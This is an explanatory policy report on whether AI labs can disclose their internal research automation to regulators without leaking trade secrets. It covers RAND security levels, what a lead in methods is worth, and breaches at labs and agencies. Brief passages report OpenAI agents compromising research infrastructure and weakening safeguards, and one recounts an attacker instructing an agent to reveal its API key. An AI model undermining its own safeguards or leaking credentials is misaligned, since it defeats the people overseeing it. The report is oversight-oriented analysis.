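# Trade secrets and security risks of disclosing internal AI research practices to regulators

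## Why would a regulator want to see inside an AI laboratory, and what would it see?

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. Lawmakers call them frontier developers and usually define them by revenue and by compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Like most industrial research departments, their laboratories keep much of their work secret. Governments have mostly focused on what these companies sell. They now also have reason to ask how the companies work, because AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, and some legislators, scientists and company leaders want the state to track or restrain this change.

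A regulator can't enforce a rule about research without seeing some of the research. But the records it would need to see are largely the ones a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would most want. How serious this overlap is depends on what the rule requires and who reads the records.

### What AI research consists of

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training run adjusts as the model processes data. Large runs are expensive, so researchers test their ideas on a small scale first. To find out whether a different mix of data would yield a better model for the same compute, for example, they write the code, train several small models with and without the change, and compare the results. If the gain persists in larger models, the change goes into the next large run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a post about its own use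 of AI, divides this work into six phases, following a scheme by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

AI research automation means that AI systems carry out these phases with little human direction. These systems are agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files and launch jobs, and that may work for hours on a single instruction. Automation comes in degrees. A researcher who asks an agent to fix a broken script has automated a small part of the building phase. In a fully automated laboratory, agents would choose the question, run the experiments and build the best idea into their own successor. A regulator would want to know where frontier developers fall between these two cases.

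### How far it has gone

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and compared models against those times. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, however long the model takes. In METR's original results, frontier models' time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities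 were still growing exponentially.

The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and so needs a way to recognise them. METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction looks more like these tasks than like debugging, so people could still be choosing the direction even if models have a long time horizon.

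OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published in November and subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports how well agents do the jobs the company's own researchers give them. OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The trend would overstate the agents' improvement if researchers had learned which jobs agents are good at, and understate it if they had begun assigning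 more ambitious ones.

One of the September figures is OpenAI's statement that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This measures running time, and an agent can run all night and produce nothing of use. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents write.

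For a whole laboratory, the best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain. When they included models from all developers in the comparison, the speed-up shrank to 1.4 times. It is therefore fairly clear that improvement has sped up, but not by how much.

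### The rules at issue

Some people worry about recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could go wrong out of public sight. A model that covertly pursues goals its makers never intended could end up working on the training of its successors. Or the loop could run smoothly and let one company build up power without anyone outside noticing.

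Smaller failures have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. In October, according to EconoTimes, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards against problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI still wants to keep automating research, partly because an automated researcher could also work on safety, but it concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

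The lightest proposed rule is a duty to measure and report. OpenAI itself wants governments to require developers to publicly track their progress towards AI that can improve itself. California and New York have passed laws under which developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models inside the company, including models they have not released. A stricter rule would require extra safeguards once a developer's research had sped up by a given factor. Anthropic's own safety policy already contains an early-warning threshold for automated research, and a legislature could write something like it into law.

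A law might go further and cap the compute that agents can spend on research they devise themselves, or require a person to approve each change to a large training run. The strictest version would forbid AI systems from building their successors. Some support for binding rules comes from within the industry. Kahn reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for mandatory safety rules and said he hopes the industry slows down.

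The stricter the rule, the less a regulator can rely on the company's word. A company has much more to gain from hiding a research programme that the law forbids than from misreporting a figure that has no consequences for it.

Many existing rules would not cover this activity because they apply only once a model is released. Companies have their strongest models internally before release, and may never release some of them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that these internal models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and far more permissions. An internal research system may read the company's codebase, write experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

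Kwon and Casper reviewed four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. Under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, enforcement would apply only to systems that a company releases, so even a dangerous in-house model would face none. The European Union's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those that exist solely for scientific research, and the limits of that exemption are untested. The California and New York laws mention internal use explicitly but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

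It is also harder to decide when to assess an internal model. An assessor can start from a released model's launch date, but an internal model may change from week to week as the company retrains it and connects it to other systems. After a release, customers complain, outside researchers run tests and journalists write about the results, while internal use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circular problem. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but the officials would first have to know which company to ask. Regulators in other dangerous industries get information more routinely. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

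### Who would read a disclosure

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR received, put the central estimate just below two. It added that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two versions are consistent, but only the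 private one showed how close the estimate was to two.

Public disclosure reaches the widest audience and is the least safe, because rivals can read it too. An outside evaluator such as METR sees much more than the public does, on terms the company has agreed to. At Anthropic, those terms let the company remove any non-public information from what METR published.

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator can compel answers and impose penalties, but it then has to store what it collects. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions in METR's report as a condition of getting it at all, and urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted version. Stix and colleagues recommend a less adversarial approach, in which companies share information about the capabilities, test results and safety measures of internal systems with cleared staff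 and the relevant agencies.

Disclosure is most awkward when the recipient is another government. If two states agreed to limit automated research, each would want proof that the other was complying, but each state's laboratories also have to guard against theft by the other's intelligence services.

### An invented laboratory

Calder is a hypothetical frontier AI developer with 300 researchers and about 5,000 AI agents working at any hour. The agents all run on Calder-6, an unreleased model, and the company is preparing to train Calder-7.

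One Monday a team leader tells an agent to look for ways to train models with less compute. The agent proposes changing the order of the new model's training data so that harder material comes earlier. It writes the code and launches 40 small training runs over two nights. Three show a gain, and a second agent checks the analysis. On Wednesday the team leader spends ten minutes on a one-page summary and approves the change, which will save Calder 9% of the compute for Calder-7.

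Calder keeps records of all this, as any laboratory must to repeat its own work. An inspector who arrived on Thursday could ask for any of the following.

| Record | Evidence of who did the research | Evidence of how |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Every instruction from a person, and every step the agent took alone | The idea, the reasoning behind it and the dead ends |
| Training code and its history | Which changes an agent wrote and who approved them | The method itself, ready to copy |
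| Experiment results | How many experiments agents launched, and how quickly | Which ideas work, and by how much |
| Compute ledger | The share of processor time that went to jobs agents started | The size and timing of the Calder-7 run |
| Approval records | Whether a person made the decision, and after how long | Which changes Calder thought worth keeping |

The inspector wants to know whether a person or an AI system thought of the new data order. The agent log shows that the agent did. It wrote down the proposal and its reasons at 2:14 on Tuesday morning, having received no instructions since the day before. But that log entry also contains the details Calder wants to keep secret. If Calder blacks out the proposal, the inspector can't tell whether the agent suggested a minor change or an important research idea, a difference that would matter under a rule against AI systems building their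 successors. If Calder leaves the proposal in, the inspector learns how to save 9% on a frontier training run. The failed experiments are also valuable, because a rival who saw them could skip 37 experiments.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

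## Which parts of AI research are secret, and what are they worth?

The harm from a leak at an AI laboratory depends heavily on what leaks. Some material would let a thief run a finished model the same day, while other material would only spare a rival a few weeks of failed experiments.

### What a laboratory keeps to itself

Model weights are the easiest secret to picture because they make up one very large file. Anyone who copies it can run the model at once and adapt it without paying for the research or training behind it. But the thief gets only that model, which falls behind as its makers build better ones.

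Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better models from the same compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists among them new model designs and training procedures, techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and ways of running a finished model more cheaply. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but can then use it to improve every model they train. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved each language model they built afterwards.

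Training data recipes specify which text a model learns from, how to clean it, and in what proportions and order to use it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much such recipes contribute. They took an openly published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better designs. Patel and Han caution that small models gain more from careful data than large ones do, and that much design work served to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

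Laboratories usually also keep secret how much compute they used to train each model. A rival who knows that figure and the model's public test scores can estimate how good the company's methods are. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed more, so they had probably been underrating Anthropic's methods. McCandlish conceded that publishing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively but said the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A company's total spending on compute is easier to find out. Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x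 per year*.

Research plans show which directions a laboratory considers promising and how it will divide its compute among them. Negative results show which ideas failed. Rivals can learn little about either by studying the finished product. Both are valuable because experiments are expensive. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the processing used for experiments. In that model, a laboratory that could skip half its experiments would progress about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45) from the saved compute alone. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives a rough idea of the sums involved. It reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding all earlier research and test runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts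 who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served other purposes too, but DeepSeek probably spent far more on developing its training method than on the final run.

Companies sometimes change their minds about what to keep secret. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. In November OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic published its own in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that laboratories rarely share such data.

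### Why know-how leaks more easily than weights

A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop. RAND's earlier guidance on weights includes this at the second of its five security levels. A company can't restrict a research method in the same way, because researchers need it to do their work. The method is in the code on their machines, in design documents, chat threads and slides for executives, and in the memory of everyone who has used it.

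A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal by listening to people talk, but a useful trick may take only two sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. For example, attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer design that most language models use, is short enough to explain in a conversation. Releasing a product can also reveal an idea. Once a company released a model that reasoned at length before answering, competitors could see that the approach worked and start reproducing it.

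Automating AI research adds to the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team's secrets to another. Automation also puts more know-how in writing, because an agent's log records its reasons for dropping an idea, which human researchers often don't write down. At Calder, a single archive would hold these hunches and dead ends, making it an unusually attractive target for theft.

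### RAND's five levels of protection

To work out what it would take to protect such know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts rated how feasible each attack would be for adversaries of different strength, and how well defences would hold. The team then calculated the gap between the two ratings and tightened or relaxed the levels accordingly. The resulting list has 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The other six matter mainly because people can pass ideas on. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing details out of an employee in conversation and approaching former staff.

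Each level aims to stop one class of adversary, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary | Size of the attack | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, access by role, informal need-to-know sharing |
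| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, travel rules, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

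Even the fifth level promises only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most such operations.

The weak points were mostly human. Experts judged that even an amateur could carry out several attacks that rely on the defender's mistakes, such as using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and getting information from former employees. The participants worried most about spying through people, including staff who talk too freely at conferences or among friends, and technical controls do little to prevent this. Stopping one disgruntled researcher requires the third security level, at which security begins to slow the work down.

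Above that level, security becomes much more expensive and disruptive to research. Compartments limit what any one spy can learn, but AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, and the fifth level bars anyone from working across the most sensitive compartments. Companies might need government help to reach the top two levels. Among the experts, intelligence veterans mostly thought shielded rooms were worth the money, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted it.

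The framework doesn't rate any actual company, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft. By their own count, only one of the twenty participants had expertise in AI research, so the report is more useful for understanding how secrets get out than which ones matter. Its reasoning also applies to regulators, because its list of attacks includes finding a less secure copy of sensitive data, and an agency that stores a laboratory's methods holds such a copy.

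### What a lead in methods is worth

A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore often measure better methods in effective compute, which is the number of operations a training run uses multiplied by the efficiency gain from those methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on this measure but describes it as a simplification that neglects important features of algorithmic progress.

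Estimates of the yearly gain vary. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold drop each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* (2025) gives a rough guess of 4.5-fold a year for tasks people care about, such as software engineering, because reinforcement learning and better data add gains that text-prediction scores miss.

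*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given capability was falling roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10,000 chips would need fewer than 300 two years later. The paper placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which made it possible to compare models that had never taken the same test. Such estimates are sensitive to the starting point, though. If the first model to reach some level used compute wastefully, its successors look like larger advances than they were.

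Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, though compute might still be the most important resource for research. His evidence includes three Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The improvement must have come from later stages of training, where companies publish little about their methods. Those stages also use compute, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of better methods, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures.

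If methods improve sixfold in a year, methods that are *m* months ahead multiply effective compute by at most 6^(*m*/12). The table gives the results for all three estimates.

| Lead in methods | Threefold a year | 4.5-fold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 4.5 times | 6 times |

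Suppose a rival has $1 billion to spend on training and steals every method from a company three months ahead. At the sixfold rate, it could train as if it had up to $1.6 billion. Leads of a few months are realistic. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 units a year. That gap equals a little over four months of progress, or at most about 1.9 times the compute.

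The true value is lower than these figures for several reasons. Much of a year's progress reaches everyone through published papers and openly available models, and rivals find some of the rest on their own. A company may also be ahead because it has more chips, which a thief can't get from a document. Even a complete description may not work elsewhere if it depends on the owner's software or on engineers who know its quirks. Gains also don't simply multiply, since a rival may already have a different fix for the same problem.

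The same stolen document could be worth little to a small group and a great deal to a state with large data centres, because many methods help large runs far more than small ones, and some do harm at small scale (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the Transformer with the older design it replaced. The Transformer produced a 6-fold gain in effective compute at 10¹⁵ operations and a 28-fold gain at 10¹⁷, and extrapolating to the scale of its debut in 2017 gives about 91-fold.

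Some plans for international control rely on this difference. They would let methods become public, assuming that inspectors could watch every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's disclosure undermines such plans because frontier models need less compute than many people had assumed. If that is right, more groups could use a stolen method, and inspectors would also have to watch smaller clusters.

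The sixfold rate may be out of date. If algorithmic progress has since doubled in speed, a three-month lead is now worth what a six-month lead was before, and its maximum value rises from 1.6 to 2.4. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence of this, but it covers only well-specified tasks, and Tadepalli attributes much of the speed-up to more compute for experiments.

### How secrets age

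A secret loses its value when a better method replaces it or a rival discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how fast disclosed information loses value. If a company describes methods that are six months ahead of a rival's, and a thief obtains the document three months later, the rival will have advanced and the methods will be only three months ahead. Their maximum value will have dropped from 2.4 to 1.6. After six months the document offers the rival almost nothing. Old filings are therefore much less dangerous than a live connection to a laboratory's records.

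Single methods can lose their value even faster. Calder's new data order saved 9% of the compute for its next model, which makes each unit of compute go about 1.1 times as far. If the industry's efficiency grows sixfold a year, it gains that much in about nineteen days, and if it grows threefold, in about a month. A leak of this one method would embarrass Calder but hardly change its position, whereas the archive of agent logs could contain hundreds of such methods.

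Averages like these hide the rare idea that changes the whole field. A company that had kept the Transformer to itself would have held an advantage that grew with every increase in compute. Companies can't be sure in advance which ideas will be this valuable, which is partly why they prefer to redact broadly.

### The recipe or the outline

Companies and regulators often assume a summary is safe to disclose once the technical details are removed. American officials argued over that assumption after the Second World War. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb. Officials thought citizens of a democracy should know about nuclear weapons. They also expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway, and wanted to show tens of thousands of former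 employees what they could and couldn't discuss.

General Leslie Groves, the project's director, was known for being strict about security, but he believed that the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical ones, which the report left out. His critics replied that a general outline of the American programme would save a rival a lot of time. The Soviet programme did use the report as a guide to isotope separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for thousands of engineers new to the subject. Its omissions were also clues to which approaches would probably fail. The historian Michael Gordin judged that, in the context of the late 1940s, the critics were more right than wrong.

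Soviet spies also delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. The report's outline and the stolen details reinforced each other, so nobody can say how much time the report saved by itself. The Soviet Union didn't need either to get a bomb eventually, since it could probably have built one without spying within a few more years.

An outline of AI research has less left to reveal than the Smyth Report did, because much of the general approach is already public. But testing an AI idea can take far less work. In 1945 a country that knew which isotope methods worked still had to build enormous plants. A rival who learned only that Calder had gained from reordering its training data could try dozens of orders in small runs over a few nights, as Calder's own agent did. For ideas this easy to test, the outline gives a rival most of what it needs.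 For a large engineering system it gives much less, because the rival still has to build the system.

The harm from disclosing a summary therefore depends on what a rival would do differently after reading it. "Data ordering produced most of this year's savings, and we have stopped work on a new model design" names no method, but a competitor could use it to decide where to spend compute and what work to stop. "Agents began 70% of our experiments, and a person approved every change to the next model" is closer to the information needed for a rule on automated research, and it doesn't help anyone choose an experiment. It could still persuade a rival that handing research to agents is worthwhile, though OpenAI and Anthropic have already argued this publicly.

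## Does telling a regulator make theft more likely?

Filing a secret with a regulator must add some risk of theft, because it creates another copy to steal. How much risk it adds depends on how easily a thief could already get the same material from the laboratory, how well the regulator guards its copy, and how much the copy contains.

### How secrets already leave laboratories

Leaks through staff changing jobs are the hardest to prevent, because much of what staff take with them is legal to take. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, noted that researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets to a new employer, sometimes in another country. Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

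Companies have sued to stop departing employees from taking secrets to rivals, with little success so far. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over source code and other information that it said departing employees had taken. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, the second time for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's staff knew Li might have done so. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling leaves open whether any secrets reached OpenAI.

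In a newer, undecided dispute, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, and OpenAI countersued on 27 November. OpenAI alleges that someone worked at OpenAI for six months, then returned to Apple with confidential information about an unreleased device, and may have joined for that purpose. Each company denies the other's claims, which concern consumer hardware, not AI methods. OpenAI also said that 400 people had left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

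Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment put the number above 1,000. The documents described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that planned to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

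A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google* (Hess, 2026).

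Chhabria's description is worrying in a different way from the espionage charges, because if a disorganised thief could copy files from Google for a year, a professional could probably do better.

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories, and Toner judged that much of it could help train advanced models. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that outsiders gained access the same year to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted availability, through a chain of breaches at third-party tools. Laboratories already trust suppliers with some of their secrets, so a regulator would not be the first outsider to hold them.

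Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, requires no break-in, because anyone with an account can ask a model millions of questions and train on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two senators that actors linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

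*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Toner, however, had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The advisory has the newer evidence, but some of its details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, yet lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, among the models copied. Distillation copies what a model can do and reveals little about how its makers built it. It works equally well whether or not the company has filed anything with a government.

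None of these thefts began with a government filing. This is weak evidence that filings are safe, because governments have so far received few laboratory secrets.

### What happened to bodies that hold other people's secrets

Agencies that collect confidential information from many companies have a longer record. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, receives company accounts through a system called EDGAR. In 2016 hackers exploited a flaw in the part of EDGAR that accepts test filings, which companies send to check that a document will go through. They stole thousands of files, some containing earnings that the companies had not yet announced. The SEC later sued nine defendants, alleging they made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements.

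The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that the intruders might have profited from it. It first said they had not accessed personal data, then found they had seen the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people. A regulator that loses a laboratory's methods might likewise need a year to find out, and a rival could have used them by then.

The federal courts keep sealed documents in the same electronic filing system as public ones. In August 2025, after Politico reported a breach that might have exposed the identities of confidential informants, the judiciary acknowledged sophisticated and persistent attacks on the system. The New York Times reported that investigators had found evidence of Russian involvement. In its statement, the judiciary did not list what the intruders had taken, but said that most documents in the system are public. Any serious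 loss would therefore come from the sealed ones. These can include trade secrets, because companies that sue over stolen secrets often have to describe them to the court under seal.

The courts had begun keeping the most sensitive filings on paper or on computers with no network connection after an earlier breach, which they disclosed in January 2021. This kind of security is inexpensive if an agency needs to hold only a few very sensitive documents.

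The third case involved CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which ran a programme that required chemical plants to report dangerous materials and explain how they protected them. An intruder got into the programme's online tool from 23 to 26 January 2024 through a flaw in products from the software company Ivanti. CISA (2024) told participants in a letter that the intruder might have seen surveys of the plants' chemicals, assessments of their weak points, site security plans, information submitted to vet staff, and user accounts.

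CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any of the data or moved from the tool into other systems, but it could not rule out theft. It notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The plants' files were encrypted, and CISA said in a statement quoted by The Record that the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. If that is right, the intruder could not have read the files even after copying them all, whereas the thieves who stole from the SEC could read what they took.

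Congress had let the law behind the chemical programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. CISA had lost its authority to inspect the plants but still held their security plans. An agency can avoid this kind of exposure by deleting information it no longer needs.

Government bodies also face insider risks. In July 2026, a court sentenced John Harold Rogers, a former senior adviser at the US Federal Reserve, to three years in prison for lying to investigators who were looking into whether he had shared confidential data with Chinese operatives (Bloomberg, *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets*, 2026). The conviction doesn't establish what he shared, if anything.

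METR is the closest parallel to a regulator of AI research because it already holds confidential information from several frontier developers. In an account of two incidents earlier that year, METR (2026) described four categories of data, the most sensitive of which covers model designs, training processes, release dates and companies' internal incidents.

In March 2026 a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written control software switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and told an agent to reveal its API key, the password that lets software use a model. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors,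 and because the developer had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived. METR and its security consultant found no sign of any compromise beyond the stolen key and credits.

In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems. METR had accidentally exposed an endpoint that could query a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but someone had mistakenly added some data from non-public models. The attackers tried the endpoint in passing, and METR found no indication that they discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported it. METR had taken the endpoint offline during its first response and then put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw.

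METR believes neither incident exposed its most sensitive category of information, which it keeps under tighter controls that seem to have worked. But METR specialises in AI and takes security seriously enough to pay outside experts, and it still put sensitive results in the wrong database. A government agency with hundreds of filings to sort could easily make the same mistake. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications to a separate environment.

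### Why a shared store attracts more effort

A spy who breaks into a regulator holding filings from five laboratories gets the methods of all five, for perhaps the same effort as breaking into one laboratory. If attackers spend in proportion to the likely reward, the regulator faces more determined attacks than any single laboratory and needs better security just to have the same risk of theft.

Criminals already break into one organisation to reach the data of many others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that breached an online software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. Another attacker reached data from thousands of organisations through a single vendor. At one software company, intruders went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A regulator that checks its logs once a day might learn of such an attack only after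 it is over.

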